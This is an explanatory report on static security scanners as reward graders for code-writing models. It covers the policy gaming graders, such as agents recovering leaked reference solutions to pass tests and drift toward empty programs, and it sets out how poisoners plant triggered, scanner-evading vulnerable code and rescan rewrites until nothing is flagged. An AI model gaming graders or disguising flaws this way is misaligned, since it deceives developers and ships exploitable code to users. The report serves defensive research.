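# Security scanners as graders for code-writing AI, and poisoned code built to evade them

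## How code models are graded in training, and what a security scanner does

Code-writing language models are neural networks that turn a written request into a program. Developers first train them on large collections of existing code, then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the kinds of program that scored well more likely. The usual check is a set of functional tests, which run the program on sample inputs and compare its output with the expected output. These tests show whether a program does its job but provide very little information about whether an outsider can abuse it.

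A static security scanner is a program that looks for vulnerabilities in source code without running it. Software teams already use scanners widely, and a scanner needs neither test inputs nor a reference solution, so it seems easy to add one as a second check in training. But scanners miss some flaws. Training against a scanner may lead a model to write code with flaws the scanner misses, and an attacker who wants a model to produce vulnerable code can plant training examples that contain such flaws. Whether a defender can stay ahead of this attacker depends a good deal on how the training loop and the scanners work.

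### The training loop

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as fine-tuning a pretrained model using rewards from automated checks. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" and any automated check whose result affects the reward a "grader" or "verifier".

One cycle of the loop starts with a batch of prompts. Suppose one asks for a function that takes a user's name and returns that user's email address from a database. The policy writes several different programs for this prompt, which it can do because it draws each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a large run with 32 questions in each training step and 16 answers to each question. A sandbox, an isolated environment, then runs every program against the tests, and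 the results are turned into a number called the reward. Finally, an update adjusts the network's weights to make programs with a high reward more likely and programs with a low reward less likely, and the next batch begins.

Two of the programs for the lookup task might differ in a single line:

```python
# string formatting
cursor.execute("SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = '%s'" % name)

# parameterized
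cursor.execute("SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

Both versions return Alice's address for "Alice" and nothing for a name that is not in the table, so both pass the tests that a programmer would naturally write. But the string-formatting version pastes the name into the text of the database query, which allows an attack called SQL injection. If someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name, the first quotation mark closes the string early, the rest becomes part of the query, and the condition holds for every row in the table. The parameterized version passes the name to the database library separately, and the library treats it as plain data whatever it contains. A programmer might catch the flaw by luck if they tested the formatted version with a name like O'Brien, because the apostrophe would cause a syntax error.

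Recent models still often write code that works but is insecure. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 119 short programming tasks in five languages. Each task has a functional test suite and a separate security test that runs the program on an attack input, and the prompts do not mention security. Among the newest flagship models of seven families, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's programs passed the functional tests 94% of the time, so about 66% passed both kinds of test, a share called the functional-and-secure rate. Every family had narrowed the gap between functional and secure code since its earliest model in the study, on at least one of the two measures used, but none had closed it.

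Feedback from functional tests can even lead a model to write less secure code. In the experiments of *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs that reassemble fragmented network data. All three passed the full public test suite, but attacks succeeded against them in 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 conclusive attempts. The programs ignored a rule about overlapping fragments that was in the protocol notes but not covered by the tests. Another model, MiniMax-2.5, wrote code for a web protocol. When it had no tests, 25% of attacks on its code succeeded, compared with 42% in a setting where its code passed every test. This was one model on one protocol, and the figure was 25% again in a third setting, so the increase shows only that this can happen.

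Developers have already trained on material with the same weakness. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 patches that entered an open coding agent's training set because they had passed their tests. A language model reviewed the patches and judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, and two further model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. Most of the wrong fixes have no evident bearing on security, but one drops a login component's checks for an encrypted connection and for the signature method. During training, such a patch counts as a success. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* also shows that having the complete training record does not make it easier to detect the errors a verifier accepts. Detecting them takes outside evidence, which for security is usually a held-out security test, meaning an executed exploit or other check that played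 no part in training.

### Adding a security score

The simplest way to bring in a scanner is to mix its verdict with the test result:

r = (1 − w) × t + w × s

Here t is the test score (usually the share of tests passed), s is the security score, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this form, with s set to 1 if the detector reports nothing and 0 otherwise. A program that does not run receives −1. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) sets w to 0.4 and computes s from the findings of Bandit, an open-source scanner for Python.

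Both halves of the reward are necessary. When Yao and colleagues rewarded code quality alone, the policy drifted toward writing empty programs or only comments, which contain nothing for a detector to flag. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, met the same problem and chose an all-or-nothing rule. A response that fails any check gets zero reward, and a response to a secure-coding task must contain code to earn the full reward.

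The extra grader adds a modest amount of time to training. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), which combines five reward components, rates static checking as quick, though its checker, Pylint, looks for defects in general, not security flaws specifically. Liu and colleagues found that their security analyzer was slow to start, so running it once per program slowed training. Batching the programs let them analyze thousands of snippets in under a minute.

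The update does not use the reward directly. It uses the advantage, a measure of how much better a program did than expected. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Yao and colleagues use, typically trains a second network to estimate what to expect. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics, compares each program with the others written for the same prompt. For a group of G programs with rewards r₁ to r_G, program i has the advantage

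Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the program more probable and a negative one less probable. Two further terms in the formula for the update keep each step small and hold the policy near a reference model.

An example group contains four lookup functions: a correct version of each of the two kinds above, and a broken version of each that fails every test. If the scanner flags string formatting and passes the parameterized query, the advantages are as follows.

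| Program | Tests only | Weighted reward, w = 0.4 | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterized, correct | +1.00 | +1.39 | +1.73 |
| String formatting, correct | +1.00 | +0.28 | −0.58 |
| Parameterized, broken | −1.00 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| String formatting, broken | −1.00 | −1.39 | −0.58 |

If the reward comes from tests alone, training reinforces the injectable and safe functions equally. The weighted reward separates them, but at w = 0.4 the injectable function still has a positive advantage, so the update makes it more likely. Raising w above 0.5 would make that advantage negative, but it would also give a positive advantage to code that is safe and does not work. The all-or-nothing rule avoids both outcomes, but it gives a nearly correct program no more reward than nonsense, which slows learning on hard tasks.

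If the scanner misses the flaw, every program in the group has s = 1, and the security score drops out of the formula. The numerator becomes (1 − w)(tᵢ − mean(t)) and the denominator (1 − w) std(t), so (1 − w) cancels and leaves the values in the tests-only column. A scanner that reports nothing on a whole group therefore has the same effect on the update as no scanner. In the pilot evaluation of *SecureCodeRL*, Bandit reported nothing on any program, so the security score was always 1.0. If the programs in a group also get the same test score, as Liu and colleagues point out, all the advantages become zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

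*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. This matters when a flaw is only rarely hidden from the scanner. If 16 programs all pass the tests and the scanner flags 15 of them, the unflagged one has an advantage of √15, about 3.9, whatever the value of w. The developer wants this if that program is the only secure one in the group, but if it contains the same flaw in a form that the scanner misses, training reinforces the disguise just as strongly.

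### How scanners find flaws

Most scanners that appear in work on language models belong to one of two families. The simpler ones match patterns. They parse the program into a syntax tree and search it for shapes that their rules describe. The tree is a nested structure in which a function call, for instance, is a node with its arguments as branches. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes Bandit as building this tree and running a set of security plugins on it. Most rules for Semgrep, another widely used scanner, work similarly, as short templates that follow the syntax of the code.

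The Bandit rule relevant to the lookup example is *B608*, which looks for strings that resemble database queries and that the program builds by formatting or joining pieces. Such a string alone produces a low-confidence report, and passing it to a function such as `execute` raises the confidence to medium. The string-formatting lookup matches this pattern, but the parameterized lookup does not because its query string is constant.

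The other family of scanners follows data through the program. GitHub's CodeQL stores the code in a relational database and runs queries over it. CodeQL's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* documents its rule for this flaw, which covers queries built from user-provided data without sufficient sanitization, and gives a pair of user lookups much like those above. The analysis needs a list of sources, where untrusted data enters (such as a field in a web request), and a list of sinks, where that data can do harm (such as the query text given to `execute`). It reports a flaw if any path leads from a source to a sink without passing through a step that makes the data safe.

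Ordinary data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays unchanged. Taint tracking also follows anything the program derives from that value. This is needed here because the formatted query is a new string that contains the user's name. CodeQL offers both kinds of analysis, either within one function or across the whole program, which takes longer. In the parameterized lookup, the name reaches `execute` as a separate argument, not as part of the query text, so there is no dangerous path.

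The two approaches can disagree about the same line. In GitHub's *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, an exchange on CodeQL's public issue tracker, a user asked why Bandit flagged a formatted query and CodeQL did not. A maintainer replied that building a string that looks like a query is harmless unless user-controlled data flows into the string and the string reaches a point where something executes it. The user's code appeared to involve Pandas, a data-analysis library whose data tables CodeQL did not model, so CodeQL would have missed any path through them. We can't tell whether Bandit's warning was correct without knowing where the name in the query came from.

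This matters in training because the typical program is one short function. If a function receives `name` as an argument and the code shows no web request, a taint tracker may find no source. Yao and colleagues report that CodeQL was unexpectedly ineffective on one of their benchmarks, but they don't explain why. They wrote their own source-to-sink detector, which treats user inputs as sources and is deliberately quick to flag code.

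### Misses and false alarms

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalog maintained by the research organization MITRE, is the standard vocabulary for kinds of flaw. Most scanners attach a CWE number to each report, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) distinguishes a weakness, which is a kind of defect, from a vulnerability, which is a particular instance that an attacker can exploit. CWE lists weaknesses, with 943 entries by the count of Liu and colleagues. The 246 analyzers surveyed by Hermann and colleagues could together detect 161. Entries differ greatly in importance and some concern hardware, so the ratio doesn't measure protection, but it does mean that many kinds of weakness have no scanner rule.

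A miss, or false negative, is a vulnerability that a scanner does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report on code that is secure. Recall is the share of vulnerabilities that the scanner reports, so it equals one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of reports that are right. If 20 of 100 programs are vulnerable and a scanner flags 15, 10 of them correctly, it has missed 10 vulnerable programs and raised 5 false alarms. Its recall is 10/20, or 50%, and its precision is 10/15, or 67%.

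Developers tend to ignore a scanner with many false alarms, but a training loop acts on every one. This does little harm when a safe program can be written in two ways and the scanner flags only one, because the policy can adopt the other. Yao and colleagues accept false alarms for roughly this reason, preferring a detector that pushes the policy toward code that is easy to reason about. False alarms do more harm when the task requires the code that the scanner flags. Lunghi and colleagues gave scanner alerts to models that were writing web applications that had to listen on all network addresses, a setting that one Semgrep rule flags. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. The experiment used prompting rather than training, but a reward based on the scanner would push models in the same direction.

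When a scanner fails to flag an insecure program, that program gets a full security score, and nothing else in the reward corrects the error. High precision doesn't prevent this. A scanner with perfect precision and 50% recall never penalizes a secure program, but it still gives half of the vulnerable programs the same score as secure ones.

### What an attacker can reach, and what an attacker knows

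The misses described so far are accidental, but an attacker can exploit them on purpose. The attacker plants material, called the poison, in the training data so that the finished model writes vulnerable code, called the payload, for its users. To keep routine evaluation from finding the payload, many attackers also make the model write it only when the prompt contains a trigger, which is some chosen text or code.

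Fine-tuning data gives an attacker the most direct access. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers to prompts, so whoever supplies an answer can put the payload in it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so an attacker has to manipulate the prompts or the rewards. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoors in RLVR* that about 200 poisoned items were enough to plant a backdoor against a model's safety training without changing the verifier.

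Coding tasks also tend to come with a reference solution, a program or patch that the task's author vouches for. Developers use it to check that the tests are sound, and sometimes to calculate the reward. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, similarity to the reference solution is one of five reward components. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a recent model, describes how building a project with the reference patch applied can leave behind files that reveal the solution, which agents sometimes recover and use to pass the tests. If a reference patch contained a payload, an agent that copied the patch would be rewarded for passing the tests.

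An attacker gets the widest access through the environment, which is the package of tasks, surrounding software and scoring rules in which the policy practices. Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, runs a public hub where contributors publish environments as ordinary Python packages, and it announced that it would use many crowdsourced environments to train its model INTELLECT-3. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) considers an attacker who controls a whole set of tasks, including the reward, and either publishes it or circulates an altered copy of a known one. Some of the agents it targeted went on to write vulnerable code on neutral tasks. These agents rewrite their own instructions and tools while the underlying model stays fixed, so the results do not carry over directly to training a policy.

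A defender can use a scanner to filter fine-tuning answers and reference solutions before training, and to grade the policy's own programs during training. A scanner is less useful against a poisoned environment, because the fault may lie in what the tests require rather than in code that matches a scanner's rule.

An attacker's knowledge of the scanner matters as much as access. An attacker who doesn't know which scanners the defender uses can only write flaws that look innocent in general and hope the scanners miss them. One who knows which scanners are used can study their rules and avoid the patterns in them. One who can run the scanners at will doesn't need to understand the rules, and can produce a disguised vulnerability by rewriting the payload and rescanning it until the report comes back empty, ideally checking each time that the flaw still works.

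Anyone who knows the name of a popular scanner can easily run it. Bandit is open source, CodeQL's documentation links to the code of each query, and Semgrep can be downloaded with its public rule sets. An attacker can therefore test a payload in advance unless the rules are private or the choice of tools is undisclosed, and that protection ends if someone leaks or guesses the configuration.

The policy in training is in a similar position to the attacker with unlimited scans, though it has no intent. It receives a single number for each output instead of a report, but it receives many of them. The main run in *DeepSeek-R1* used 512 outputs per step for 10,400 steps. At that scale, the graders would return about 5.3 million verdicts.

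## What theory says about the limits of scanners

A defender who learns of a gap in a scanner can write a rule to close it. But computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems programs can solve, shows that no set of rules can close every gap if the scanner has to judge every possible program. A training loop can refuse some programs, though, so the defender has more options than this result suggests.

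### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can decide any non-trivial property of what a program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem applies only to properties of a program's behavior, such as whether an outsider can alter its database queries, if we count those queries as part of the output. A scanner can still check without error whether the program's text contains the word `execute`.

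The proof idea is easiest to see in an example. Møller and Schwartzbach, in *Static Program Analysis*, a set of university teaching materials, use a variable that changes its value only if some arbitrary calculation finishes. The same trick works with the string-formatting lookup:

```python
def lookup(cursor, name):
    search()
    cursor.execute("SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = '%s'" % name)
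    return cursor.fetchone()
```

Suppose `search` is a harmless calculation that takes no input. The lookup function is then exploitable if and only if `search` finishes, because the injectable query runs after it. A perfect scanner would therefore have to determine whether any given calculation finishes, which is the halting problem, and no program can solve that in general. For instance, if `search` looked for a counterexample to a conjecture about whole numbers and stopped when it found one, the scanner would have to settle the conjecture to judge the lookup function.

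The difficulty doesn't depend on endless loops. Suppose the function runs `search` for only as many steps as `name` has characters, then uses string formatting if `search` has finished and a parameterized query if it hasn't. This version always returns, but it is vulnerable exactly when `search` would eventually finish. Rice proved that the general result also holds for functions that always return an answer.

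Møller and Schwartzbach list three requirements for a perfect analyzer: it misses no errors, raises no false alarms and always gives an answer. No automatic tool can meet all three on all programs. A scanner can easily meet two and still be useless, by flagging everything (no misses) or nothing (no false alarms). *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) proves a version of Rice's theorem for verifiers, tools that check a stated claim about a program and answer either "true" or "don't know". A verifier is sound if its "true" answers are always right. For claims about input and output, a sound verifier can prove every true claim only if each claim holds for all programs or for none.

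Every scanner also makes infinitely many errors. If one made only finitely many, its developers could list the exceptions in a table and obtain a perfect scanner, which Rice's theorem rules out. So adding rules one at a time will never eliminate all the errors.

The theorem gives no error rate, though. A scanner might err only on programs so rare or strange that no programmer or model would ever write them, and all of its errors could be false alarms. Real computers also have finite memory, so an analyzer could in principle check every state a program can reach, but this is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. In practice, the important limits come from choices that tool builders make for ordinary engineering reasons.

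### Why practical scanners give up soundness

A sound analysis accounts for every possible execution of a program, so a sound scanner misses no flaw of the kinds it covers. To finish in reasonable time, it over-approximates: it also considers executions that can never happen, which leads to false alarms. For example, it may follow both branches of an `if` statement and report a flaw in one that never runs.

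*In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto on program analysis, describes how far practice departs from this ideal. Livshits and colleagues, who wrote it, knew of no realistic whole-program tool that wasn't deliberately unsound in some way. The usual cause is a few language features that are very hard to model. JavaScript's `eval`, for example, runs a string as code. A sound tool has to assume that an unknown string could do anything, so it would raise alarms about much of the program and slow down as it tracked all the possibilities. A practical tool may therefore treat `eval` as doing nothing unless it can work out the string in advance. Reflection in Java, which lets a program find and call its own parts by name while it runs, causes the same problem.

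Livshits and colleagues call an analysis "soundy" if it handles most of a language soundly but deliberately ignores a few features that experts know about. They argue that many uses, including security analysis, can tolerate this. That seems reasonable for code by programmers who use `eval` for ordinary purposes, but the argument is weaker for a grader. A policy still earns full reward when its code has a flaw that passes through an ignored feature, and a poisoner can choose such a feature deliberately. For example, the lookup function could fetch the database's `execute` method by a name it assembles at run time. A tool that ignores calls it cannot resolve would then lose track of where the query goes. They also ask researchers to document their unsound choices, which would help honest users but also give attackers a list of places to look.

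Such documentation is often missing. In the survey of 246 security analyzers by Hermann and colleagues, 147 papers discuss no limitations, and 21 acknowledge trouble with dynamic features such as reflection. Another 53 analyzers follow data only within a single function and ignore or approximate calls to others, so they may miss a flaw that spans two functions. Only 19 papers contain formal proofs, and 8 of these concern soundness. The survey defines soundness unusually strictly, as the absence of both misses and false alarms. By Rice's theorem, a proof of soundness in this sense can cover only restricted programs or a simplified model of programs.

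### Flaws that no pattern describes

Better handling of `eval` would not help when the flaw is something the program fails to do. *CWE-862*, MITRE's catalog entry for missing authorization, gives the example of a function that looks up employee records with a parameterized query, which prevents SQL injection. But the function never checks who is asking, so an attacker may be able to read any employee's record.

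The parameterized lookup from the previous section has the same flaw if the email addresses are private, but is secure if it belongs to a public directory. Since the code is identical in both cases, no analysis of the code alone can distinguish them. This limit is separate from Rice's theorem, because the scanner lacks information about who should have access.

Confirming that a program contains a check does not solve the problem either. MITRE's second example is a message board that verifies the user's password but not whether the requested message is addressed to that user, so anyone who logs in can read other people's private messages by requesting their numbers. MITRE rates automated static analysis as having "limited" effectiveness here. Tools can recognize common authorization libraries but have difficulty with custom schemes, and a rule that flags every function without a check will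 raise false alarms on functions meant for everyone.

Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, found that omissions of this kind are the dominant pattern in working but insecure programs from language models. On their 899 tasks, scanners reported a weakness of the right type in 15% of insecure programs and 12% of secure ones. If half the programs were insecure, such a report would raise the probability that a program is insecure from 50% to only about 56%. On tasks whose security tests enforced requirements the prompt never stated, every method that judged the code alone performed poorly, including a language model that answered yes or no.

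A developer can supply the missing information as rules. For example, given a rule that every function reading private messages must first call `can_read`, a scanner can look for functions that don't. But someone has to write such rules for each project or training task, which removes much of the appeal of a ready-made scanner.

### Rejecting what the tool cannot prove safe

Rice's theorem applies to a tool that must give the right answer on every program. A grader can still accept only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. Rice remarked that special methods would exist for particular functions. Møller and Schwartzbach point out that static analysis with suitable approximations can give guarantees about all executions, which testing cannot do.

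A simple version for SQL injection would accept a Python program only if the query text in every call to `execute` is a constant string. It would also have to forbid `eval`, run-time method lookup and any other route to the database. A scanner can check this from the syntax tree. The rule accepts the parameterized lookup and rejects the string-formatting one. It misses no SQL injection if the list of forbidden features is complete and the database treats the supplied values as data.

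The rule also rejects some secure programs. Suppose a web page lets visitors sort a table by a column of their choice. Database libraries generally do not accept a column name as a parameter, so programmers often insert it into the query text after checking it against a fixed list. This is safe, but the rule rejects it. A policy could still do the task by writing a separate constant query for each column, though the code would be longer. Strictness is therefore more practical in training than in a review of existing software, where someone would have to rewrite code that already works. But some tasks require a forbidden feature, and on those the grader would penalize every correct solution.

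A strict grader also has to accept enough programs to be useful. Cousot and colleagues note that a verifier that always answers "don't know" is vacuously sound. In training, such a grader would affect the update no more than a scanner that never reports anything.

The developer can make the grader's work easier by asking the policy to supply part of the argument. Cousot and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks a given claim about a program, from analysis, which must also find the claim. They prove that analysis is strictly harder when there are infinitely many possible claims. If the policy states, for example, what is true of the program's variables each time a loop repeats, the grader only has to check that claim. Proof-based graders, discussed later among the tested defenses, work this way. They still guarantee only the stated properties, so a proof that a program has no SQL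 injection would not reveal a missing permission check.

### Repeated attempts

Most scanners in use are neither sound nor secret, so an attacker can keep rewriting a payload until nothing flags it. Suppose the defender runs k scanners, each of which misses a given rewrite with probability m, and all misses are independent. One rewrite passes every scanner with probability mᵏ, and the chance that at least one of n rewrites does so is

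P = 1 − (1 − mᵏ)ⁿ

If three independent scanners each miss half of all rewrites, one rewrite passes all three with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. An attacker who tries 20 rewrites succeeds with probability 1 − 0.875²⁰, or about 0.93. On average, the attacker needs eight attempts. Each further independent scanner with the same miss rate doubles that number, so ten scanners would raise it to 1,024. A language model can produce that many rewrites automatically.

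The assumption that scanners fail independently is doubtful. Engineers faced the same question when they tried to make software reliable by having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote. That method works only if the versions fail independently, and *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) concluded that neither experiments nor subjective arguments can justify the assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Scanners have similar reasons to fail together, since many of them target the same well-known weaknesses and ignore the same difficult language features.

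Scanners do not all miss the same things, however. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase*, a 2026 experience report, compared several analyzers on one body of code and found that tools which all claimed to detect buffer overflows gave different results. IKOS, the most rigorous of them, missed a memory leak that Clang-Tidy found. But only one tool covered floating-point overflow, so a defender who ran all of them would in effect have had a single scanner for that kind of flaw.

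The table shows how some of these assumptions change the result. Every scanner in it misses half of all rewrites.

| Scanners | One rewrite passes all | Attacker succeeds with 20 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Three, independent misses | 0.125 | 0.93 |
| Three, identical misses | 0.5 | over 0.999 |
| Ten, independent misses | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Three the attacker can run, plus one hidden, all independent | 0.06 | 0.47 |

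Correlation between attempts has a different effect from correlation between scanners. If half of all payloads escape detection however they are written and the other half never do, an attacker with one fixed payload succeeds with probability 0.5, no matter how many times they rewrite it. This protects the defender only if the attacker cannot switch to a different payload.

More scanners also mean more false alarms. If three scanners each independently flag 10% of secure programs, together they flag 27%. *Finding SQL Injection and Cross Site Scripting Vulnerabilities* (Algaith, Nunes and colleagues, 2018) studied combinations of scanners because the detection and false alarm rates of individual tools are usually unknown.

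Adding a scanner that the attacker cannot query lowers their chance of success more than adding one that they can. In the last row of the table, the attacker finds a rewrite that passes the three known scanners, then submits it without knowing the fourth result. More attempts make finding such a rewrite more likely but don't improve its chance of passing the hidden scanner, so the overall chance of success never rises above 0.5. If the attacker could run all four scanners, 100 rewrites would bring success with probability 0.998. The hidden scanner helps less if it tends to miss the same code as the known ones. The poisoning experiments later in the report measure how often disguises also work against scanners the attacker did not query.

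Poisoners usually plant many examples, which also gives the defender more chances to catch one. If ten planted examples use unrelated disguises, and each has a 50% chance of evading the hidden scanner, the chance that all ten evade it is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If all ten use the same disguise, that chance rises to one half. A single real finding could lead the defender to inspect everything else from the same source, if it stands out among the false alarms.

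A scanner that outside attackers cannot query stays hidden from the policy only if it plays no part in training.

### Equal rewards for secure and disguised code

Suppose the policy writes four lookup programs that all pass the functional tests. Two are secure, one contains a disguised vulnerability, and one has the same vulnerability in plain form, which the scanner flags. With w = 0.5, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of about 0.217. The flagged program has an advantage of about −1.73. The other three each have an advantage of (1 − 0.875)/0.217, or about +0.58, so the update treats the disguised vulnerability the same as secure code. These advantages are the same for any w above zero.

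What this does to the finished model depends on how often the policy wrote each kind of program before. An idealized calculation shows why. If training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model, the best policy gives a program y the probability

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. Two programs with equal rewards therefore keep their original ratio. Suppose the reference model writes secure code 50% of the time, the plain flaw 45% and the disguised flaw 5%. If β is small enough for the plain flaw to disappear almost completely, the result is about 91% secure code and 9% disguised flaws. The share of vulnerable programs has fallen from 50% to 9%, which is a large gain even though disguised flaws have nearly doubled.

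On a harder task, the reference model might write secure code 2% of the time, the plain flaw 94% and the disguised flaw 4%. After the same training, 33% of programs are secure and 67% contain the disguised flaw. The scanner reports almost nothing in either case, so the developer cannot tell from its reports which one has happened.

Once the plain flaws are gone and every program passes its tests, training no longer favors disguises, but it does not remove them either.

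Code with a disguised flaw can also earn a higher average reward than secure code, because secure code often has to handle more cases and so has more chances to fail a functional test. If the scanner clears both, and secure programs pass the tests 80% of the time while flawed ones pass 95%, their average rewards at w = 0.5 are 0.90 and 0.975, so training favors the flaw. A false alarm has a larger effect. If the scanner flags the secure version and misses the disguised flaw, a working secure program earns 0.5 and a working flawed one earns 1. A later section covers experiments that use held-out security tests to show how often scanner scores differ from actual security.

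### Who moves last

An attacker cannot change planted data after handing it over. A developer who keeps the files can scan them again a year later with new rules, or with a scanner that did not exist when the attacker tested the disguises. The attacker made thousands of attempts at each disguise, but only against older tools. Even if the new scanner misses half of the disguises, it finds the other half.

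This advantage is greatest before training. A developer who finds poison after training learns that a model may be compromised, but still has to retrain or replace it, and needs records of which data went into which model. The advantage disappears if the developer keeps downloading new versions of a dataset or environment, because the attacker can then revise the disguises.

In reinforcement learning the order is reversed, because the developer chooses the grader first and the policy then adapts to it for thousands of steps. Even a rare disguise will appear many times. If one in every thousand of the policy's programs is disguised, about 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain at least one, or roughly 160 groups in 10,000. An outside attacker has to recognize and save a successful rewrite, whereas in training the update makes a disguised program more likely whenever it gets a higher reward than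 the others in its group. If the developer adds a rule halfway through the run, the policy starts adapting to it with the next batch.

The developer can move last by ending the training run, which fixes the weights, and then running a held-out security test that the policy never adapted to. This works only while the results stay out of training. If the developer uses the test as a reward in the next run, the policy will adapt to it too. Even using the test to choose the best of ten finished models makes it a grader in a weak sense, since the chosen model may have scored well partly because the test missed some of its flaws.

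A poisoned environment combines the two situations. The package is fixed, so the developer can inspect it again, but the vulnerable code comes from a policy that adapts to whatever the package rewards.

The advantage of moving last also depends on how good the defender's tools are by then. An attacker who expects scanners to improve can leave out a permission check, and next year's rules will not find the omission either unless someone has written down who should have access.

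## How many known vulnerabilities scanners miss

Rice's theorem gives no error rate, so researchers estimate one by running scanners on code they know is vulnerable and counting the flaws missed. Estimates of the share missed range from about half to nearly all. Much of this spread comes from differences in how studies decide which code is vulnerable and what counts as a detection.

### Synthetic test programs

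Esposito, Falaschi and Falessi (2024) found in *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools* that missed vulnerabilities were a larger problem than false alarms, which had long been the main complaint about scanners. They ran eight Java scanners on the Juliet suite, a set of short methods that the US standards agency NIST wrote for testing such tools. Each method either contains one particular type of weakness or is a safe version of the same logic, and its name shows which.

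According to their documentation, the eight tools together could detect 79 of the suite's 112 CWE types, or 70%. In the tests they detected 38, or 34%, even though one correct report was enough for a type to count as detected. The best individual tool detected 12 types. The tool whose documentation listed the most types, 58, detected 9 of them.

The tools were usually right when they reported a vulnerability. Four of the eight had a median precision of 100% across the vulnerability types they detected, while five had a median recall below 50%. The scoring somewhat overstated precision because it did not count a report of the wrong type on a safe method as a false alarm.

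### Real projects

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real software, so researchers usually rely on public records of vulnerabilities that developers have fixed. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) used such records to collect 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code from 1,116 open-source projects, covering 2016 to 2025. Half contain a recorded vulnerability, and the other half come from just after a fix. The researchers ran Semgrep, three releases of CodeQL and three releases of Infer, an analyzer from Facebook, on the snapshots.

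A snapshot counted as flagged if the scanner reported anything in the changed files the study selected for it. If the scanners were finding the recorded flaws, they should have flagged the vulnerable snapshots much more often than the fixed ones.

| Scanner | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
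| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |

Only Infer's 2024 release flagged vulnerable snapshots clearly more often than fixed ones, and its 2026 release lost that advantage. The newer CodeQL release flagged almost three times as many vulnerable snapshots as the older one, but it also flagged almost three times as many fixed snapshots. Counting only the vulnerable snapshots would therefore overstate CodeQL's improvement.

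A single rule, which produced 63% of Semgrep's findings, explains its result. The rule reports any call to `memset`, a C function that fills a block of memory, and it flagged 3,837 vulnerable snapshots and 3,932 fixed ones. A security fix elsewhere in the file doesn't remove the call, so the alert remains.

Tang and colleagues also examined the projects where a scanner's score had fallen most from one year to another. In these projects, 6 of CodeQL's 39 findings and 2 of Infer's 620 were on a line that the vulnerability's fix changed. Semgrep flagged seven of the vulnerable snapshots, but none of its alerts concerned the recorded flaw. One of these snapshots, from the XML library libxml2, has a variable named `delete` in its C code. A Semgrep rule meant for the C++ `delete` operator treated assignments to this variable as freeing memory and reported eight errors. The study still counted this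 as a detection because the snapshot was vulnerable. These projects are extreme cases, so the proportions may not hold for the whole set.

The scoring could also work against the scanners. In 11 of 20 pairs that Tang and colleagues checked for Semgrep, the vulnerable and fixed snapshots had no scored files in common, and sometimes the file scored for the vulnerable snapshot did not contain the flaw. The 46.5% therefore does not measure recall, but it does show that an alert somewhere in a changed file is very weak evidence about a particular vulnerability.

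Some misses were unambiguous. In the monitoring program Nagios, a request such as `#help` passed a null pointer, which refers to no valid memory, to a function that used it without checking. CodeQL reported nothing. Tang and colleagues then tried an additional null-pointer rule, which also found nothing because its analysis treats pointers as valid by default and did not follow the null value from the calling function. In BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux, the flaw was a missing check that a device had paired securely. The two CodeQL authentication rules the researchers examined look for outside data reaching a sensitive condition or operation, and a missing check creates no such data flow for them to detect.

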